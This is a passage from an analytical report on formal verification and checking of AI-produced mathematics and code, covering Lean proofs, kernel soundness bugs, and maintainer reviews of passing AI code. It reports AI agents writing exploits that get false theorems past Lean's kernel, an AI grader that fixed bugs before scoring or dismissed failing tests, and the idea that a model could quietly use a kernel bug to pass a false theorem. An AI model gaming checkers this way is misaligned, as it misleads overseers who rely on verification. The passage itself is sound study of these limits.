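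Miranda disagrees with Bastounis and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Miranda asks whether a theorem is true, which a formal proof of a faithful statement settles. Bastounis and colleagues ask whether a particular written argument is right, and a formal proof of the same theorem doesn't settle that. A written proof leaves out many steps, and there is usually more than one way to fill them in, so it may be unclear which formal proof counts as its translation. Readers who want to learn the ideas or reuse the lemmas still need somebody to judge the prose.

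### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues make a second, broader claim, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument uses a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

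The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if the equation has no solution for some *n*. If it has a solution for every *n*, then *r* is undefined and there is nothing to translate. No program can always determine whether an equation of this kind has a solution, even for one value of *n*. A translator with a device that could do so could try 0, 1, 2 and so on. It would eventually find a suitable *n* if there were one, but otherwise it would search forever and never be sure. Determining whether such an *n* exists is unsolvable even for a machine that could solve Turing's halting problem. The researchers extend the argument to show that ambiguities in mathematical text can sit arbitrarily high in the standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

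This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, just as Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for every possible program. It doesn't predict how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics, and a human referee couldn't resolve every such case either. A translator could disclose the ambiguity without resolving it, by adding the assumption "if such an *n* exists" to the formal statement or by leaving the existence of *n* as a separate claim for somebody to prove. Either would show the reader that the textbook relied on an assumption.

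Their Lean example shows a more ordinary danger. They choose a polynomial for which no suitable *n* exists and define *n* with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. So *n* is 0, *r* is 1, and the remark can be proved in Lean. Mathlib often gives a function a convenient value where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, which is also why the matrix translation failed. A reader who doesn't know the convention can't see it in the statement.

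In spring 2026, Meta reported that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of about 500,000 lines. Other AI models did most of the checking that the Lean statements matched the textbooks. Lean users soon objected. Jack McCarthy examined one book, for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and couldn't find a statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry section and reported that every result the system had proved was already in Mathlib.

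This is far worse than the rates in *Beyond Compilation*. Part of the difference is probably due to the task. Most of the 227 statements came from undergraduate books and used ideas that Mathlib already defines, while a whole advanced textbook requires new definitions, and a mistake in one of those carries over to every theorem that depends on it. The users' comments concern particular books and aren't a systematic audit, so they don't give an error rate for all 26.

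### A misleading Goldbach conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to state, which makes it a good test of whether a short formal statement can mislead. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading formal version for even numbers from 6 upwards. In simplified form, it looks like this:

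```lean
theorem goldbach_like (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      p + q - n = 0
```

The last line means only that *p* + *q* is at most *n*, though a reader will probably take it to mean *p* + *q* = *n*. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0. For example, 3 + 3 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the last line for every even *n* from 6 on.

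Karazoupis submitted his version with its proof to Comparator Live, an online form of Comparator, where it passed all six kernel checks. It added no axioms, contained no `sorry`, and used the standard definitions of primes and arithmetic. He then checked in ordinary arithmetic whether the primes 3 and 3 add up to each of 999,998 even numbers, and they did only for 6.

The kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem is true under Lean's definitions. Comparator couldn't help either, since the statement itself was misleading. The flaw misleads people through the look of the formal code. Replacing `p + q - n = 0` with `p + q ≤ n` would give an equivalent statement that no reader would mistake for Goldbach's conjecture. This is a presentation effect, except that it changes a reader's opinion of what was proved instead of a grader's verdict on the proof.

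Karazoupis built the example to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does. The error would be easy to catch. A reader could check which primes the theorem gives for 20 and find 3 and 3, which do not add up to 20, or could try to derive *p* + *q* = *n* from the statement in Lean and fail. The proof uses the same two primes every time and is far too short for a problem that has been open since the eighteenth century. If the proof ran to several million lines, its length would no longer be a clue, and a reader would have only the statement to go on, where the minus sign looks ordinary.

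## Case reports from proof assistants and verified software

Karazoupis wrote his misleading Goldbach theorem as a demonstration, and a reader can find the problem by trying a few numbers. In 2026 AI systems produced formal proofs on the scale of 13 million lines of Lean, which nobody can check that way. Mathematicians and programmers have reported what happened when they examined these proofs. A single report can't show how often problems occur, and even many reports are a poor sample because people choose which theorems to formalize and which programs to attack.

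### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it.

In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic had a group of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the agents finished in eleven days. People suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines, some 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate.

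The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checks one theorem at a time and assumes that any other theorems used in the proof are true. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass, though nobody would have proved either. When the last open theorem closed on the evening of August 17, one agent wrote that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

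The next morning, the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole collection as one Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's version. Comparator then confirmed the statement and the axioms, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

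The agents' reviews of one another's work were less reliable. Agents usually considered whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early, but not all. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The reviewer checked again and found that it had cancelled a multiplication on the side where cancelling isn't valid. In another case, a reviewer argued that a lemma held, and another agent found a counterexample. AI graders of written proofs make the same kind of mistake, but here it could only waste time, because a false lemma has no proof and any theorem that needed it would have stayed unproved.

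A different problem is that some lemmas are true but narrower than their names suggest. The argument needs only special cases of well-known theorems by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others, and the agents proved only those cases. This doesn't weaken the final result, whose statement mentions only whole numbers, but Anthropic's documentation warns readers not to cite any of these lemmas as a formalization of the general theorem.

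Few people can repeat the check, because a clean build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. Buzzard had to borrow a machine from Anthropic. Updating the project is also laborious. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of its proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair.

Mathematicians had used proof assistants to settle doubts before, with far more human labour. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to validate one of his own theorems and which volunteers completed in July 2022. It also cites Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof's first reviewers had worried about its heavy use of computer calculations. Hales reports that formalizing it took about 20 years of human work and produced about 500,000 lines.

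Each of the three projects confirmed its theorem, which is strong evidence that those theorems are correct. The results are only weak evidence that published mathematics is reliable in general, because people rarely spend years formalizing a result they expect to be wrong.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a Lean library of more than 900 files. *TauCeti*, the project's own description, explains that AI systems write the code and take it through an AI-driven review. People set the direction and can report problems, but they leave the fixes to AI.

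When Buzzard wrote his Xena Project post in November, he knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups. A mathematician might define one of these groups by listing a few generators and the equations they satisfy, and one wrong symbol can produce a different group.

An error of that kind would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a definition that was too loose would not. If one entry on the list accidentally described every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but nearly worthless. The size of Axiom's proof makes such a crude error unlikely, because the resulting theorem would have a very short proof, but a milder error could remain.

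Tau Ceti's definitions could be checked against a second set. In 2019 the Lean developer Floris van Doorn presented a human-written Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, without a proof (outlined in van Doorn (2019), *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*). If someone proved in Lean that his definitions and Tau Ceti's describe the same groups, a mistake would go unnoticed only if both contained it. Van Doorn skipped routine proofs inside his definitions by using an axiom that proves any statement, so anyone reusing the definitions would have to supply those proofs first.

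### How many of OpenAI's 722 papers Lean has checked

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 the company had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more as the company obtained them. Reports over the following weeks gave very different figures for how many papers had a Lean version.

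| Published | Source | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Actu Alt Plus | Papers whose main result Lean had checked | 162 of 722 (22%) |
| October 10 | Leech and colleagues | Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
| November 12 | Xena Project | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% |
| November 12 | Xena Project | Theorems with Lean code | 290, about 38 of which don't state the paper's main theorem |

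The first two figures probably describe the same thing with different denominators. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) divides by the number of papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives its other percentages as shares of the 372 problems, and 42% of 372 is about 156, close to 162.

Buzzard's 45% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because he was counting any Lean code at all, as a share of papers. His percentage comes to about 325 papers, but he also gives 290 as the number of theorems. The figures may differ because OpenAI published almost two papers per problem, so one Lean theorem could accompany several papers, or because the 45% is a loose estimate. Subtracting the 38 from the 290 leaves about 252 theorems for which the Lean code at least states the main result. The rise from 162 fits OpenAI's promise to keep adding formalizations.

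Lean had checked 22%, 42% or 45% of the release, depending on the date, the denominator and whether a partial result counts.

One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive result in itself, but a reader who saw the Lean file beside the paper could easily assume that it covered the conjecture. (The complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was different, since there the Lean theorem did match the main claim.)

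Checking that a formal statement matches its paper is sometimes easy. The release includes a 199-page proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis: no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see "little room for rigging". They also link to a separate check of the proof by someone outside OpenAI. But when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the papers. Buzzard reported in November that people still hadn't done the necessary checks for many papers, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

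### Three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for new mathematics.

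A kernel would have rejected a proof containing that sign error, so the case fits the argument for formal checking. But it is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. If about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, the one error had a 55% chance of being in that group even if Lean made no difference. Three separate errors would all have been in that group by chance about 17% of the time.

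The withdrawals are better evidence of how errors spread when a model cites its own unchecked work. The same release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. In a prose proof, this dependence looks like any other citation, but in Lean the list of the theorem's axioms would reveal any result the author had only assumed.

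### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance, and the official kernel accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to a kernel bug and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix one hour later. They released a corrected version the same day.

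The kernel, the program that enforces Lean's logical rules, had omitted a check on one unusual kind of definition, so a person could get it to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. De Moura distinguishes this from a flaw in Lean's logic, because the rules themselves were sound.

The false proof had also passed nanoda because of a second, unrelated bug. Someone else had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the report on the official kernel, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that several people were finding such bugs at once because models had become good enough to find them.

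Lean's release notes support his suggestion. This table shows the soundness bugs (those that let Lean accept a false theorem) that the developers fixed that summer, each listed once.

| Version and date | New soundness bugs fixed | Effect on proofs from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | 1 | None if the user checked them with Comparator |
| 4.32.2, July 28 | 1 (the Collatz bug) | Comparator could accept a false theorem |
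| 4.33.0, August 10 | 3, and 1 possible | For one of them, Comparator could accept a false theorem |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | 3 | All three mattered |

That makes eight confirmed bugs in under two months. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three in September by using the company's internal models to attack the kernel. Earlier in 2026, people working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, whose first versions date from the 1980s. Paulson points out that programmers have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

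The burst of reports came from people searching kernels with stronger tools, not from kernels suddenly getting worse, and the bugs had probably been there for some time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) adds that all three September bugs required deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter to someone who receives proofs from strangers or from an AI model under pressure to succeed, but hardly at all to a mathematician checking her own work.

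The Collatz proof was also easy to suspect, because a short refutation of a famous conjecture attracts experts who expect to find an error. A false proof of a dull technical lemma that everybody already believed could go unnoticed in a library much longer, since nobody would have a reason to check it closely.

### What a second checker caught

Five of the eight bugs could affect proofs that users checked in the recommended way with the official kernel alone. The release notes also indicate what would have happened if those users had also run an up-to-date nanoda.

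The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that nanoda didn't share the Collatz bug, and the reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) indicates that running nanoda as well would have protected users from the other bug that got past Comparator. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for the first of the September bugs, and nanoda rejected both. Another September bug was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which nanoda doesn't use. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on the third September bug, so it would have stopped known attacks on four of the five bugs.

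The two September exploits at least partly answer one of Paulson's objections, that he knew of no case where a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. However, an AI agent built both exploits while looking for bugs in the official kernel. Someone who wants a false theorem to pass both checkers can look for a bug in each, as the Collatz proof showed.

Checkers written by different people can still share a bug, and a port will usually repeat the original's bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel, but the Lean developers believe it did not have the September bug that nanoda shared.

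The September fixes came ten days after Anthropic announced its Fermat proof, so the kernel and the copy of nanoda that had accepted the proof probably both had the bug they shared. The proof is very unlikely to have exploited that bug by accident, because someone has to construct the exploit on purpose. The proof is public, and anyone with a large enough machine can run it through a corrected checker.

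### Bugs in verified software

People use proof assistants to verify software as well as mathematics. Because verified software runs on real machines, its proofs depend on more assumptions, and other people can test those assumptions by running the software.

The classic test of a verified compiler is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If the versions behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

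One of the compilers the researchers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved in Rocq that its output behaves as the source program does. They found bugs that produced wrong code in the early stage that reads C and simplifies it, which had no proof at the time. They also found cases where CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit. The formal description of the processor's instructions omitted the size limit, so the proof was valid but didn't rule out such instructions. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them. The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, although they found bugs in that part of every other compiler. Six years of processor time spent testing a newer development version turned up no wrong code.

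Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
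| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The proofs worked for the protocol, which is the set of rules by which the computers agree and the part people find hardest to get right. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the protocol, such as how the operating system handles files and messages.

The same thing happened in 2026 to lean-zip, a compression library that its developers had verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A programmer had a Claude agent test the library over a weekend with 105 million runs on varied inputs. The tests found two problems, neither in the code the proofs covered. One let an attacker disable a program that used the library, and no specification ruled it out. The other was a memory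 error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Regehr (2026), one of the Csmith researchers, compared the episode to his own experience with CompCert.

As stated, the lean-zip theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, and it doesn't cover files created by another program or an attacker.

The word "verified" on a commercial product can mislead buyers, because it may be applied to a whole library when the proofs cover only part of the code. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that advertises formal verification. According to Symbolic Software, which is one party to a heated dispute, Cryspen closed the fixes Symbolic Software proposed, accused it of bad faith, and then published a reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification.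 The five vulnerabilities don't by themselves show that any proof failed, because a vulnerability counts against a proof only if it is in code that the proof covers.

### Kernel failures and statement failures

Kernel bugs and statement errors are hard to compare directly, because people report kernel bugs per program and statement errors per theorem. Still, statement errors are much more common in ordinary use. In OpenAI's release, the Lean code omitted the main theorem for about 38 of 290 results, or 13%, though OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. When an older AI agent translated textbook theorems, at least 24% of its translations compiled but meant something different from the original. None of the reports above describes anyone getting a false theorem past a kernel by accident. The known cases of false theorems getting through are the Collatz proof and the exploits that people and AI agents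 built while looking for bugs.

Verified software shows a similar imbalance, with 14 of Fonseca's 16 bugs in specifications and connecting code and two in the tools.

Both counts miss failures. If an AI model found a kernel bug and used it to prove an unremarkable theorem, people might not notice, and stronger models make this more plausible than it was when mathematicians wrote every proof. Statement errors are even easier to miss, because the proof still passes the checker and many of the statements have never been read carefully.

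Kernel bugs and misstated theorems also differ in how they are repaired. After a kernel fix, one person can rerun every stored proof and see which ones fail, but a misstated theorem passes every rerun, so somebody has to find it by reading.

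## Expert reviews of passing work, and tasks that have no full check

Reading the work also reveals faults that nobody wrote a test or theorem to catch, such as code that works but is hard to change. Expert reviews of work that has passed its tests give some idea of how much the tests miss.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with expert review on a small set of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, one of them the Hypothesis testing library. The model never saw the tests, and its changes passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate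 documentation, and one didn't do what the task asked. The researchers guessed that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a passing change, compared with the 1.3 hours on average that the original programmers had spent on the whole task.

Four passing changes are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. In March 2026, METR ran a larger study with four paid maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They worked on GitHub as usual, but without the automatic style checks and test runs. METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests, and asked them not to reject a change for lacking tests of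 its own, since nobody had told the models to write any.

Maintainers also turn down good work, so METR had them review 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model would score 100% if maintainers accepted its changes as often as the human ones.

On average across the five models, changes passed the tests on a little over 55% of the tasks, and maintainers would have merged changes for a little over 20%. Dividing by 0.68, to allow for maintainers who reject good human work, raises the merge rate to a little over 30%, about 24 points below the test score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would therefore still not have been merged.

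That adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject human and AI changes equally often. If some of them recognized an old human change and accepted it for that reason, the 68% is too high and the models look worse than they are. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

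METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a side check, maintainers accepted a failing change on only 1 of 27 tasks, although audits of the same benchmark have found many more unfair tests than this result suggests. Maintainers' acceptance may also be rising more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence weak, and most of the difference disappears when only the best model of each period is included.

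METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. OpenAI similarly notes that such tasks come from long exchanges between people. Better instructions might have resolved many of the complaints.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress since then, along with growing difficulty in measuring it. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year. That is one person's impression of one project, but it is a reason not to apply the "roughly half" figure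 to current models.

Up-to-date comparisons of work with and without AI are also getting harder to run. METR had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 20%, and the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may be part of the reason. When METR repeated the experiment, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe this in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and consider the new data unreliable.

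### Is code quality only presentation?

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem, or solved it but broke something else. These are false accepts that a better test suite could catch. Other changes worked, but the maintainers found that the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, and GPT-5's quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

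Code that passes its tests can still be incorrect, because correctness depends on what the person asking for the work wanted. Reviewers' complaints about the quality of passing code can therefore concern correctness, not just presentation. Suppose two programmers each add sorting to a shop's software. One calls Python's built-in sort from a single shared function, and the other pastes forty lines of sorting code into six files. Both versions pass every test today. When the shop later wants its prices in descending order, someone has to edit all six copies and may miss one. A maintainer who rejects the pasted version has found a real defect. People rarely write down the requirement that code be easy to change, just as they rarely write down that sorting should keep repeated values.

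A comment reading "correct code" has no such consequence, and a maintainer who accepts a change because of it has been swayed. Formatting falls in between: line length doesn't affect what a program does, but a project can adopt a rule about it and enforce the rule with a style checker. The maintainers in METR's study had no style checker, so software could probably have settled some of their quality complaints.

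Other studies show that presentation alone affects experts' judgments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. Experienced reviewers showed the same pattern. Authorship may be reasonable evidence about a change, but it isn't part of the change, and METR was right to hide it, although reviewers may still guess it from the style.

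Experts also miss faults that a measurement would expose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents claimed made software faster. It found that whether maintainers merged a change was associated with the agent's record in that project and with whether the change removed or added code. It found no association with what the fix did or with the measurements supporting it. When the researchers reran 30 merged fixes, 9 gave no significant gain or made the software slower. The researchers chose these fixes partly because they were feasible to rerun, so 9 in 30 isn't a general rate.

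Not every project applies scikit-learn's standards. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI changes it studied, many of which added new warnings from a common style checker. A merge decision therefore depends on the project and the reviewer as well as the code.

### Checks for work that tests can't cover

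*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, gives three criteria for judging a check. Scalability is whether it can run as often as training requires, faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects, and robustness is whether it stays accurate when a model optimizes against it. The team considers tests scalable and fairly robust, but able to cover only a small part of the user's intent. AI graders are scalable and can consider far more of what the user wanted, but a model in training can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow. This seems to overrate experts, because in the 68% baseline the same kind of expert rejected nearly a third of work that the projects had already accepted.

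Besides its experiment with test rewards and a behavior monitor, the team built checks for three kinds of work that tests handle badly.

**Web interfaces.** A web page can load without errors and still have a button that does nothing. The team first gave AI judges the page's code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91), but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Averaging over 671 tasks hides many wrong verdicts, so the judges are adequate for ranking models but too unreliable for rewarding a single page.

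In the improved version, a model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, software carries them out in a real browser, and a judge scores the recording. A broken button can no longer pass just because its code looks right. Using this judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples raised one model's score from 78 to 84 on the team's human-evaluated benchmark. The judge still decides whether the page is attractive, and presentation can influence a model's taste as easily as a person's.

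For everyday requests, the team used the user's next message to judge each response. An AI judge labeled 535,737 exchanges between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Training the model away from responses that drew complaints raised its score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team calls users the most faithful verifiers, but users can only complain about what they notice. An engineer who never sorts a list with repeats would not object to the faulty sorting function.

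**Whole projects.** A request for an entire program leaves most details open, so an AI agent turns the request into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives a score. The team tested the agent on 104 projects that already had test suites, measuring how often it picked the version with the best test result from up to four. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models they tried, did so 70.4% of the time.

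The agent's early failures resembled those of other graders. It often read code without running it. Sometimes it repaired a bug before scoring the program, or argued that a failing test didn't matter. More detailed instructions helped up to a point, but an even longer version lowered the success rate from 67.4% to 59.6%. The team judged the agent against tests, so its accuracy is unknown on the parts of a project that tests miss, which are the reason for using it.

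### Levels of verification

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, sorts checks by where their standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The AI model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the text of the task | The answer obeys those rules |
| L2 | A known answer, a measurement or the result of running code | The answers given are right |
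| L3 | A property that software can decide completely | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system covering a whole class of questions | No answer is missing, within that class |
| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible |

The main division is between L2 and L3. In one of Yin's examples, a problem has two solutions, 0 and 2, and a model reports only 2. The answer passes an L2 check, which substitutes 2 into the equation and confirms that it works. An L3 check has software solve the equation and compare all the solutions with the model's, which reveals the missing 0. Substituting more numbers would reveal it only if someone happened to try 0.

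An answer from another AI model doesn't count as L2, because models tend to make the same mistakes. One system can also be at two levels. Lean's kernel is L4 for the proof, but if an AI model wrote the formal statement and nobody read it, the match between the statement and the intended theorem is only L0.

The levels describe what kind of guarantee a check gives, not how often it is right. In Yin's test on 20 mathematics problems, a model with elaborate checking solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same model alone solved all 20 each time. The classification isn't settled either. Independent AI raters agreed well with one another about which level a check belonged to (kappa 0.77 to 0.84), but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no human raters have tried.

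### Formalizing only the doubtful steps

Lean can verify some steps of a written proof while a model grades the rest. *FaithSieve*, a system by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), does this to find the first wrong step.

1. A model splits the proof into small steps without correcting them, and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each.
2. A model rates how suspicious each small step looks. The system examines the earliest suspicious one and a few before it, so about 31% of the steps go forward.
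3. A model translates what each chosen step claims into a Lean statement, and another check scores the translation.
4. If the score is high enough, an agent tries to prove the statement. For a step that looks wrong, it tries to prove the opposite. After ten minutes without a proof, the result is "inconclusive".
5. A model weighs the evidence and names the first wrong step, or accepts the proof.

Small steps matter because a strong prover can hide a mistake. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, Lean may prove *c* from *a* another way, even though *b* doesn't follow from *a*. The score for a translation is √(*P* × *C*) × *H*, where *P* measures whether the assumptions match, *C* whether the conclusion does, and *H* the overall meaning. Because the parts are multiplied, a translation with the right conclusion but none of the right assumptions scores zero.

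FaithSieve, using GPT-5.4, correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs. GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly did so in 72.3%. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The next table covers the simpler question of whether a proof is correct, and separates wrong proofs accepted from correct proofs rejected.

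| Proofs | Correct proofs rejected, direct reading | Correct proofs rejected, FaithSieve | Wrong proofs accepted, direct reading | Wrong proofs accepted, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve more than halved the false rejections but did not catch more wrong proofs. Lean mostly helped by confirming steps that the model had wrongly marked as doubtful.

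The check on the translations is the weak point. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the system had accepted. The check still helped. When Wang and colleagues loosened it, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below the model's accuracy when it only read the proofs, so formal evidence about the wrong statement was worse than no formal evidence.

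FaithSieve also uses about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a direct reading. Using as many tokens on repeated readings didn't produce the same gain. On a separate set of 200 problems, a vote over 241 readings by a smaller model was right on 51.0%, compared with 61.0% for FaithSieve using the same model. The proofs came from GPT-4o, an old model, and the olympiad set has no geometry or combinatorics, which are harder to put into Lean.

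One example in the paper shows how narrow a formal result can be. A proof had derived 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14, and concluded that *a* = 4/3. Lean verified only that *a* isn't 4/3. Wang and colleagues then add in prose, which Lean didn't check, that the right value is 4/5. This is also wrong, because doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30*a* = 48, so *a* is 8/5.

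### Fields where software can check a part

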